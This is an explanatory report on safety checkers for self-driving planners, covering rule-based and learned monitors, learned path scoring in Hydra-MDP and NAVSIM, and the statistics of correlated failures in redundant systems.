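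Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used two benchmarks, Fail2Drive and Bench2Drive. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short simulated routes with rare hazards. The routes in a pair share the same stretch of road and type of hazard, but one has familiar objects and layouts while the other has unfamiliar ones. The success rate in the table is the percentage of routes the car completed cleanly. The driving score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for each infraction.

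| Test | Success rate, planner alone | Success rate with guard | Driving score, planner alone | Driving score with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

The paper's headline 15% improvement in success rate is a relative increase, equal to 10.6 percentage points, and applies only to Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. On these routes, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%.

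On familiar routes, and on Bench2Drive, the guard made the results slightly or moderately worse. This fits the argument for rules, since the guard helped most where the planner's training was least relevant. It also means that in ordinary traffic the guard could make a car's driving worse much more often than it improves it.

The Fail2Drive figures for the planner alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. Both versions used the same trained network and test procedure, so the guard probably explains most of the difference, but running both side by side would have been a cleaner test.

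### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which has an end-to-end stack and a classical stack, uses part of the rule-based approach in a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In a talk transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how the software selects between the two stacks.

Huang justifies the second system by arguing that nobody can know whether an end-to-end network is perfectly safe without driving it forever. NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building a conventional stack whose decisions engineers can trace. A "policy and safety evaluator" assesses whether Alpamayo, NVIDIA's end-to-end model, can be relied on to handle the situation. If so, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise, the evaluator passes control to the conventional stack, which Huang called "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

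This is close to Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design, with Alpamayo as the primary, the evaluator as the guardian and the classical stack as the fallback. The classical stack may also impose its own limits, since NVIDIA says it adds "safety guardrails", but the company doesn't explain how these interact with the evaluator.

Neither Huang's talk nor NVIDIA's product page for the software specifies whether the evaluator is a trained network, a set of rules or a mix of the two. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists it as a separate part of the system, alongside Alpamayo and the classical tools. NVIDIA released a driving-evaluation model called AlpaJudge in October 2026, according to 界面's *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架，奔驰、沃尔沃等车企加速布局L3及L4自动驾驶* (2026), but the article doesn't connect that model with the evaluator in the car.

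It is also unclear which system's confidence estimate the evaluator uses. If it uses Alpamayo's own, an overconfident Alpamayo could keep control when the classical stack should take over. An evaluator that checked Alpamayo's path against the classical stack's rules would offer better protection. Huang gave no figures for how often control switches between the two systems or how often the evaluator makes the wrong choice.

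Besides the lack of any mention of a network trained on unsafe driving, the product differs from NVIDIA's 2018 proposal in two more ways. Unlike SafetyNet, the CLA's second system can drive the whole route. As Huang describes it, the choice between the systems also depends on confidence in the situation, whereas the patent's arbiter compares the hazard levels of particular plans.

During a test ride described in Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026), a demonstrator confirmed that the two stacks run in parallel. TechInformed calls the classical stack "rules-based", but the term probably describes only the planning. NVIDIA's product page refers to a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", and the company's safety report says that its driving software uses more than 20 neural networks along with conventional algorithms. If the classical stack uses these networks,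 its rules act on objects that trained networks have detected.

The two stacks may also share hardware. The CLA relies mainly on cameras and radar. Huang mentioned two Orin chips, NVIDIA's processors for cars, while Response.jp reported only one in the test car. If a single chip runs both stacks, a fault in that chip could disable both.

The human driver is still the last fallback in the CLA, because its system is only Level 2. Mercedes-Benz and other companies are developing more automated vehicles with NVIDIA's technology, but Potter reported in October 2026 that none of these projects was yet running as a full commercial service (*Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*).

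### When perception misses the object

The main objection to rule-based checkers is that they depend on the car's perception. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the RSS formula can't calculate a safe distance from them.

Smaller errors matter too. In the worked example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the required gap is 43 metres. If the front car is really travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors measure its speed as 20, the correct gap is 54 metres. The checker will therefore accept a gap 11 metres too short.

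Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this limit. Their guarantee covers planning, and they treat sensing errors as a separate problem, which they propose to reduce by having at least two independent subsystems that can detect each object. BMW's three sensor channels follow a similar principle.

Level 5's results can't show how serious the problem is, because the simulated scenes came from recordings of what the car's perception software had detected. If the software missed a pedestrian, the simulation probably left that pedestrian out too, and driving through the pedestrian's position wouldn't have counted as a collision. The 95% reduction therefore applies to collisions with objects the software had detected.

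Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard is more exposed in one respect, because it gets most of its information from the planner it checks. The same network produces the detected objects, the map of the scene, the planned path and the command. The researchers acknowledge that their safety argument holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

The obstacle rule partly addresses this with a second channel that uses radar to detect any solid object, without having to recognise what it is. Radar picks up a lot of harmless clutter, which could cause constant braking, but the guard ignores anything outside the corridor around the planned path. It brakes according to whichever channel gives the stricter limit.

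In one test, the planner accelerated towards a painted wall that it had mistaken for open road, and in another, towards an unfamiliar object. The guard intervened both times, which shows that an explicit rule with a simple sensor can catch something that a large network has misread. However, the researchers don't report how many collisions each channel prevented, so these examples don't show how often the method works.

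The objection also applies to learned checkers that work from a list of detected objects, as NVIDIA SafetyNet would. A learned checker has an advantage only if it uses sensor data that a rule-based checker doesn't use, such as the raw camera image. Inputs can matter more than whether the checker is learned or rule-based. For example, a rule-based checker with its own radar may be better protected than a safety network that shares the planner's object list.

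Better perception doesn't help with a hazard that no rule covers, such as the wobbling cyclist, but engineers can add a rule once they recognise the problem.

### Comparing rules with a learned checker

The experiments with Level 5 SafetyNet and the neuro-symbolic guard each compare a planner with and without rules. Neither includes a learned checker, so they can show that rules reduce collisions but not that rules reduce them more than a safety network would.

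It doesn't help much to compare their results with those of Redoubt, the learned checker that Wang and colleagues tested, because the teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues mainly reported detection and false alarm rates, while Level 5 counted events per thousand miles and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues counted successful routes. Each team also used a different planner and different traffic. A checker can look effective simply because the planner it supervises makes obvious mistakes, such as running red lights.

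A fair experiment comparing a rule-based checker with a learned one would use the same planner, sensors and fallback for both. The researchers would adjust the checkers until they made equally many false overrides, then compare the hazards they missed. Without that adjustment, the more cautious checker would have an advantage. The test should include objects missing from the planner's training data, where rules ought to do well, and dangerous behaviour that nobody has written a rule for, where the learned checker should have its best chance of outperforming the rules.

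Redoubt would be a good candidate for comparison with explicit rules, because a program labels its training examples. In effect, its network learns to predict the result of a distance rule. Level 5's layer applies similar rules directly to the predicted positions of other road users. Running both on the same scenes would show whether the network detects danger that the predictions miss or only reproduces the rule less exactly.

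## The case for one network that rates its own plans

Safety networks, second drivers and rule layers each add a component that needs computing power, takes time to respond and may conflict with the planner. Some developers prefer to improve the planner itself, so that a single network learns to avoid danger as it learns to drive. In many research planners, this network generates a large set of candidate paths, rates each one and follows the highest-rated one.

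### What the developers argue

Tesla is the best-known advocate of a single network. Its earlier software used separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI and Autopilot software, defended the move to a single network in a 2025 post covered in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He argued mainly that if the car steers or brakes wrongly, training can correct every layer of a single network, including those that process the camera images.

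Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle. The car can drive through it or go around it by briefly entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but it is reasonable here because the road ahead is visibly empty. He argues that such value judgements are hard to write as code and easier to learn from human drivers. He doesn't discuss checkers, but a checker that banned the oncoming lane would override the better choice in this example.

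Another reason on his list, which is reproduced in the blog essay *Introduction*, is a predictable computing delay. A checker that has to wait for the planner's path before judging it adds to that delay. According to the essay, this is an advantage, but a network trained by imitation may learn the wrong cause. It might brake whenever the brake lights ahead come on, although the drivers it copied were braking for a red light further up the road.

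Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driver-assistance systems, comes closest to arguing against a separate check. Monika (2025) reports that its vice president, Lv Peng, criticised designs that apply rules to a network's output, saying they tend to separate steering from speed control, which leads to complex modules, delays and lost information. Horizon Robotics advertises its own system as having very low delay and minimal post-processing, which could still include some rules, but gives no measurements.

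The cost argument is less direct. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the self-driving company Wayve, says he wants to spread costs over "one large intelligence". He is comparing this with building a separate network for each application, not with adding a safety network.

In practice, the products don't rely on one network alone. In *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval, Tesla describes collision avoidance as a natural result of learning from safe human driving, but it also credits the system's safety to several layers, including driver monitoring and a human who must be ready to take over. The submission reports 74–84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Emergency braking therefore still operates while the network drives, and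 the figures don't show how safe the network would be without it or without the human. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but found no details of how it works. In the article, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. Engineers can train several modules together, with corrections passing through all of them. A developer could therefore accept Elluswamy's argument about training and still add a checker. Waymo adds one, and according to Axios it considers the guardrails of pure end-to-end systems inadequate.

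### The merged network in NVIDIA's patent

NVIDIA's patent mainly claims two networks running in parallel, but it also describes a merged version called mergedNet. Shirvani and colleagues start with PlanningNet and a separately trained checker, whose error signal switches the car to a backup.

MergedNet does both jobs with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One output gives the commands and learns from PlanningNet's training data. The other signals errors and learns from the data for CheckNet, the patent's plausibility checker. Engineers can create error examples by corrupting one or more sensor inputs. For example, they might shift the camera image sideways, leave the radar data unchanged and train the second output to raise an alarm.

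The inventors expect the merged network to run more efficiently on the same hardware, and think it could sometimes perform as well as separate networks. They also concede that training several networks may in some cases have no advantage over training one on "antagonistic" data, meaning data that teach it opposing tasks. They limit this concession to hardware so reliable that engineers don't need duplicate networks to reveal random faults.

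The inventors report no experiment comparing the two designs. In their example, the error output learns from corrupted sensor data, which would teach it little about a reckless lane change made with perfect sensor data. Engineers could add examples of unsafe driving, but the commands and the error output would still depend on the same internal description of the scene.

### Scoring thousands of candidate paths

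A planner that scores many candidate paths can reject a path and also find a better one, whereas an error signal can only reject it. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential planner of this kind, which won a competition based on the NAVSIM driving benchmark.

The planner considers the same set of 4,096 or 8,192 candidate paths in every scene. These candidates come from 700,000 recorded paths, each giving the car's position and direction ten times a second for four seconds. A clustering program grouped similar paths and kept the centre of each group as a candidate.

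Because the set is fixed, the researchers could test every candidate path in every training scene before training began. A simulator used the true positions of the road and other road users to calculate whether each path would cause a collision or leave the drivable area. It also scored progress, comfort and time to collision. The network then learned to predict these results from camera and lidar data alone, using a separate output, or head, for each measure. Another head learned to predict how closely each path matched the human driver's.

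Labeling candidate plans in a simulator is a good way to address the shortage of unsafe examples. If the plans include a lane change into a cyclist, the simulator labels it as a collision without anyone having to drive it.

On the road, the planner combines the predictions into a cost for each candidate and follows the path with the lowest cost:

*cost = −[w₁ log I + w₂ log N + w₃ log D + w₄ log(5T + 2C + 5P)].*

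*I* is the score for similarity to human driving, *N* for avoiding an at-fault collision and *D* for staying in the drivable area. *T*, *C* and *P* are the scores for time to collision, comfort and progress. Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations. The best values were typically 0.01 to 0.1 for *w₁*, 0.1 to 1 for *w₂* and *w₃*, and 1 to 10 for *w₄*.

These weights can favour progress over safety, and the formula sets no minimum level of safety. Suppose one candidate merges close behind the cyclist, with *N* = 0.90, *T* = 0.90 and *P* = 1, while another waits longer, with *N* = 0.99, *T* = 0.99 and *P* = 0.8. Their other scores are equal, with *C* = 1. If *w₂* is 0.5 and *w₄* is 5, the first candidate's lower collision score adds about 0.05 to its cost, but its advantage in the last term subtracts about 0.25, so the planner chooses the close merge. The scores are invented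 and may not match real probabilities, but the weights are within the published ranges.

### How NAVSIM scores a path

NAVSIM tests planners on recorded drives. It simulates how a car would follow the planner's four-second path, updating the car's position ten times a second, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, according to *MORE* (2026).

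*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the formula for version 1, which covers 12,146 test scenes:

*score = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12.*

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. Hydra-MDP's formula also includes a factor for driving in the correct direction, but Li and colleagues left it out of their results because of an implementation problem.

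The table applies the formula to four invented paths for the car and the cyclist. All four stay in the drivable area, so DAC is 1.

| Path | NC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves over at once and hits the cyclist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves over too close behind the bicycle | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 54.2 |
| Brakes hard, then follows slowly | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 58.3 |
| Slows gently, then moves over | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 87.5 |

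The last path scores (5 × 0.7 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.875. A collision reduces the score to zero, however good the rest of the path is. But merging too close behind the bicycle still earns more than half the points, almost as many as safe but uncomfortable braking.

Version 2 also penalises driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and running red lights (TLC). It adds lane keeping (LK) and divides comfort into two measures (HC and EC). *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula as

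*score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16.*

The new version cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. It also scores a second stage for its hardest scenes. According to *CLOVER* (2026), this stage uses prepared follow-up scenes and gives more weight to those that start close to where the planner's first path ended. This tests some of the consequences of the first path without a full simulation.

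The benchmark's maintainers later corrected the way it cancels penalties. *DriveFuture* (2026) therefore reports scores from before and after the correction under different names. Mixing these scores, or those from versions 1 and 2 of the benchmark, can make one planner look better when only the scoring has changed.

### What the results show

Li and colleagues' version 1 results separate some of the effects of learned scoring.

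| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| TransFuser, which produces one path | 78.0 |
| 4,096 candidates, imitation score only | 79.7 |
| Same, with a later check based on detected objects and lanes | 79.9 |
| Hydra-MDP with 4,096 candidates | 82.6 |
| Hydra-MDP with 8,192 candidates | 83.0 |
| Same, trained to predict only the overall score | 80.2 |
| Hydra-MDP with tuned weights and a progress score | 86.5 |
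| Hydra-MDP with three larger image networks | 91.0 |

The later check raised the score by only 0.2 points, while learning a separate score for each measure raised it by 2.9. This is some of the best evidence for building safety into the planner. However, the check relied on TransFuser's imperfect perception, so the result is weak evidence about a checker with its own radar.

The comparison also favours Hydra-MDP because its heads learn to predict the same measures that NAVSIM uses for grading, whereas a planner trained mainly to imitate people does not. A higher score shows that Hydra-MDP has learned these measures well, but doing well on them is only part of driving safely.

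With the three larger image networks, the average was 98.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 98.2 for staying in the drivable area. That works out to at-fault collisions in about 158 of the 12,146 scenes, or more if some involved fixed objects, which carry a milder penalty. The car left the drivable area in about 219 scenes. In all these scenes, the planner had rated the failing path highest. It had so many candidates that most of the scenes probably offered a safer path that it had rated too low.

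Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also reached 91.0 in *Hydra-MDP++*, using only cameras and a single large image network. The original measures missed problems such as traffic violations, drifting from the lane's centre and paths that switched from left to right between frames, so they added scores for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) added a score for following the navigation route. A planner can rate only what its labels cover, so engineers have to notice each omission and write a new measure, much as they would for a rule-based checker.

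Other successors have changed the candidates. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, so the right combination is less likely to be missing from the resulting 262,144 candidates. It then narrows these to 400 for detailed scoring. *HMAD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates candidates for each scene instead of using a fixed list. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) trains a scorer on 16,384 candidates so that it can also rate newly generated paths.

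*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) partly separates rating from planning again. Its scorers are trained separately and attached to two existing planners, which remain unchanged. One planner produces 20 paths per scene and the other only eight, so the scorer has few to choose from. Training a scorer takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so adding this kind of rating can take little compute.

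### What the rating leaves unchecked

As with the ratings in NVIDIA's patent, some path always has the lowest cost, even when every candidate is unsafe. Engineers could set a minimum collision score and make the car stop or use a backup when no candidate reaches it. That would bring back an arbiter and a fallback, along with the risk of false overrides that the single-model design was meant to avoid.

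The planner also rates its paths using its own perception, so if it fails to detect the cyclist, it may give a high score to a lane change into the cyclist. Adding more candidate paths doesn't help, because the network rates all of them against the same mistaken scene.

The labels are also limited because they cover only four seconds and the other road users in the simulation don't react to the car. If the car moves over in a way that would make a real cyclist swerve in alarm, the simulated cyclist still follows the recorded path, and the manoeuvre may count as safe.

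Developers who put learned planners on real vehicles often add other safeguards. *Unleashing the Potential of Diffusion Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the safety of learned methods is hard to guarantee and that existing systems often apply rules to the output. Guan and colleagues list run-time safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

### Critics used off the road

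Large driving models can also judge a planner's work during training or testing. Developers can use NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters, to teach smaller driving models, label recordings or critique a planner during evaluation. It also writes an explanation for each path, which can help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

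An offline critic can spend minutes evaluating a decision and use information the car didn't have, such as what a cyclist did next. Its judgement can improve the next version of the planner, but it can't stop a dangerous lane change already under way. A checker in the car has to decide within a fraction of a second, using only what the sensors have captured so far.

Such a critic also makes mistakes. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super as a driver in 913 reconstructed scenes. The simulator carried out each action and updated the model's camera views to match. The tests revealed collisions and close encounters that comparisons with recorded paths had missed. A planner trained to score well with this critic could learn its errors too.

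Hydra-MDP's simulator is also a critic that doesn't run in the car. During training, it scores thousands of paths using the true positions of everything in the scene, and the network learns to predict those scores. On the road, the planner has only these predictions, which it makes from its own sensor data.

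## Do the planner and the checker miss the same hazards?

If a separate checker misses every hazard that the planner misses, it adds cost but makes the car no safer than letting the planner rate its own plans.

Shirvani and colleagues expect the differences between PlanningNet and SafetyNet to keep their misses from overlapping, so they multiply the networks' miss rates of 0.1% each to get 0.0001% for the pair. In a million hazardous situations, each network would miss 1,000 and the pair would miss one.

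The explanation is inconsistent with multiplying the two miss rates, because if the misses never overlapped, the pair would miss nothing. Multiplying the rates is correct if the misses are independent, meaning that SafetyNet is no more likely to miss the hazards PlanningNet misses than to miss other hazards. The inventors offer no evidence of independence, and their claims also cover two networks trained on the same data, where independence is least plausible.

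### How correlation changes the result

Let *p* be the probability that each network misses a hazard, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both networks always miss the same hazards. The probability that both miss is

*p² + ρp(1 − p).*

The first term is the product from the patent. In the second term, *p(1 − p)* is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. Multiplying it by *ρ* gives the covariance, which is how much the probability of a joint miss exceeds what chance would produce.

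With *p* = 0.001 and *ρ* = 0.1, the result is 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly a hundred times the value under independence.

| Correlation | Hazards that both miss, per million | Share of the planner's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% |

Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the networks. If both networks miss a tenth as many hazards, joint misses fall a hundredfold when the misses are independent, but only tenfold, from 101 to 10 per million, when their correlation is 0.1. The failure formula for Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design needs a similar correction because it also multiplies probabilities.

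A shared component can easily make the two networks' misses highly correlated. Suppose half of each network's misses happen because the same detection software failed to report an object, and the other half are independent. The pair then misses about 500 hazards per million, however different the networks are in other ways. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. SafeDAgger's safety policy could fail this way because it reads the planner's internal features, and Waymo's validation layer may be vulnerable too if it relies on the same foundation model as the planner.

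### Why separately built systems fail together

Two systems with no parts in common can still fail together, because some scenes are hard for any system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled the probability of such coincident errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one system fails on a randomly chosen case, the case is more likely to be difficult, so the other system is more likely to fail on it too.

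An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1% of hazardous scenes are hard to interpret, perhaps because a low sun is directly behind a cyclist, and each network misses 9% of these. In the other 99%, each misses only 0.01%. Overall, each network still misses about 0.1% of hazards.

Suppose also that within each group the misses are independent. Both networks then miss 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of the hard scenes, which is 81 hazards per million, and almost none of the easy ones. The correlation between their misses is about 0.08, although the networks share no software, data or sensors. In general, if the same scenes are hard for both networks, the joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in difficulty between scenes. The joint rate equals the patent's figure only if every scene is equally hard.

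If the scenes that are hard for the planner were easy for the checker, and vice versa, the pair in this example would miss only about 0.2 hazards per million. That is fewer than if their misses were independent, and close to what the inventors seem to mean by misses that don't overlap. Giving SafetyNet the opposite objective will achieve this only if it changes which scenes are hard for it. A cyclist against the sun, for example, is hard to see whatever the network's objective.

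### Experiments with independently written programs

The best-known test of independence used ordinary programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million simulated inputs.

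Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method of running several versions and voting, disputed the result, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

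One objection was that a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson reply that this counts mistakes in the code, while reliability depends on whether programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles team had not published a test of that. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs often caused failures on the same input. Similarly, a car's planner could misjudge a cyclist's speed while the checker mistakes the bicycle for part of a parked van.

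The critics also described the programming as casual and the testing as inadequate. Knight and Leveson answer that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance cases, and that the versions failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They accept that their procedures would not be enough for life-critical software. Stricter methods may have removed most of the faults, as the critics believed, but no controlled experiment had tested this.

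Another objection was that three programs that fail in different ways do not produce a majority for a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson reply that a system with no usable answer has still failed. The objection barely applies to a checker that only accepts or rejects a plan. Such a checker can miss a hazard only by accepting the plan, so when both networks miss a hazard, they always appear to agree.

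NASA led another experiment with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method closely related to the one in Los Angeles. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. The results also showed that the programs did not fail independently, which makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs built with different tools and in different languages failed on the same inputs. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts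 of the specification.

Voting still helped in all three experiments. The table gives the average failure rate of single programs and of groups of three that vote. It also gives an estimate of how often a second program fails on an input where one has already failed, which corresponds to a checker missing a hazard that the planner has missed. The vote fails only if at least two of the three programs fail, and there are three pairs, so an average pair fails together at least a third as often as the vote does.

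| Experiment | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, three voting | Second program also fails, estimate | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 700 | 40 | At least 2% | 0.07% |
| NASA, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | At least 1% | 0.6% |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 programs | 387 | 131 | At least 11% | 0.04% |

These figures support using a second system, since even the AI-written programs usually did not fail together, but they don't justify multiplying the failure rates to estimate how often both systems fail. The gap between the estimates also suggests that correlation varies too much between projects for engineers to reuse a value from another experiment.

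A very low rate of joint misses would also be hard to measure. If the patent's figure were right, engineers would need about a million hazardous situations to observe a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

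### Shared errors in image recognition

Neural networks may be more alike than programs that people write separately. The image-recognition test by Fridman and colleagues, which paired ResNet-50 with the less accurate VGG-16, allows a rough estimate of how much two networks' errors overlap. Of the 50,000 images, VGG-16 misclassified about 14,500 and ResNet-50 about 12,600. ResNet-50 was right on 4,400 of the images that VGG-16 misclassified, so both networks were wrong on about 10,100. VGG-16 was therefore wrong on about 80% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, compared with 29% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.65.

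Disagreement still revealed almost half of these shared errors, because the two networks often chose different wrong labels. A checker that only accepts or rejects could not reveal errors this way. If it were wrong on the planner's errors as often as VGG-16 was on ResNet-50's, it would catch only one in five of them.

This comparison is pessimistic for driving, because both networks learned from the same image collection, ImageNet, and some of the shared errors may come from images with doubtful labels. Errors were common in this test, and the correlation might be different for hazards that each network misses one time in a thousand. Still, the test shows that two networks with quite different structures can make largely the same mistakes.

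### A checker that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can justify multiplying two probabilities. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have no design faults.

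For the simple system, Littlewood and Rushby therefore don't ask how often it fails. They ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail. Let *p_A* be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *p_B* the probability that the simple system contains such a fault. The argument has four steps:

1. A shutdown fails only if both systems fail, and the simple system can fail only if it contains a fault.
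2. The simple system either contains a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives. A difficult demand can expose a fault but can't create one.
3. Once *p_A* and *p_B* are known, a failure of the complex system therefore doesn't change the probability that the simple one is faulty. The probability of both is *p_A × p_B*.
4. A faulty simple system may still work on that particular demand, so the probability of a failed shutdown is at most *p_A × p_B*.

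If *p_A* is 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that the simple system contains a fault, shutdown fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Difficult cases no longer invalidate the calculation, because it already assumes that a faulty simple system fails whenever the other system does.

The assessors' uncertainty about the two numbers can reintroduce dependence. Suppose they think it equally likely that the project went well, in which case *p_A* and *p_B* are 0.0005 and 0.005, or badly, in which case they are 0.0015 and 0.015. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 12.5 in a million instead of 10, because both values are high together. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can still calculate a cautious bound from estimates of three quantities.

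The result favours simple rule-based checkers over trained ones. Engineers might be able to argue that a short braking-distance program is free of faults. But a safety network is almost certain to misjudge some scenes, so its *p_B* would be close to 1 and the bound would be about the same as the planner's own failure rate. The network may still catch many hazards, but the bound does not account for them.

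A correct formula isn't enough either, because "perfect" refers to the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering spikes in sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, although other parts of Airbus flight control do. A car's braking rule has the same weakness if it relies on the planner's perception. Even if the rule has its own radar, the channel is imperfect if the radar sometimes misses a stopped car.

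### How training the planner changes what the monitor catches

A planner and its checker can become more or less likely to miss the same hazards. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured what happens when the planner keeps learning while the checker stays the same.

The experiment used the driving simulator CARLA, where an end-to-end network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car. The monitor ran conventional software and relied on a lidar sensor that the network didn't use. It tracked obstacles ahead, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car was too close to stop comfortably in time.

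The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every crash with the monitor allowed to brake during the last two seconds. Coverage is the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented. This table shows the results with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road.

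| Version of the driving network | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove best without the monitor, crashing 26% less often than version 2. When both had the monitor, however, version 5 crashed 18% more often. It had already learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. Version 5 with the monitor also did worse than version 2 with the monitor in the other three traffic conditions.

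Version 5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over all four conditions. An engineer who had measured the monitor's coverage with version 2 and assumed it still applied would have predicted 0.107, an underestimate of 39%.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Without the monitor, their cars crashed at least once every four kilometres or about that, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The set-up also prevented the monitor from causing crashes by braking unnecessarily. Even so, a developer can't assume that a better planner makes the whole car safer. The researchers ask whether training the planner on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further, which is a concern for NVIDIA's option of using SafetyNet's alarms to train PlanningNet.

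### Which differences reduce shared misses

Engineers can make a checker differ from the planner in several ways, and each removes different common causes.

| What differs | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A type of scene missing from one data set | Scenes missing from both, or the same labelling mistakes |
| Objective | A blind spot from learning only good driving | An object that neither network detects |
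| Capacity | An error tied to one network's size or precision | Gaps in common training data |
| Sensors | Glare on a camera or a failed sensor | A cyclist hidden from every sensor by a van |
| Hardware | A worn-out chip or a flaw in one chip design | Anything that both networks have learned wrongly |

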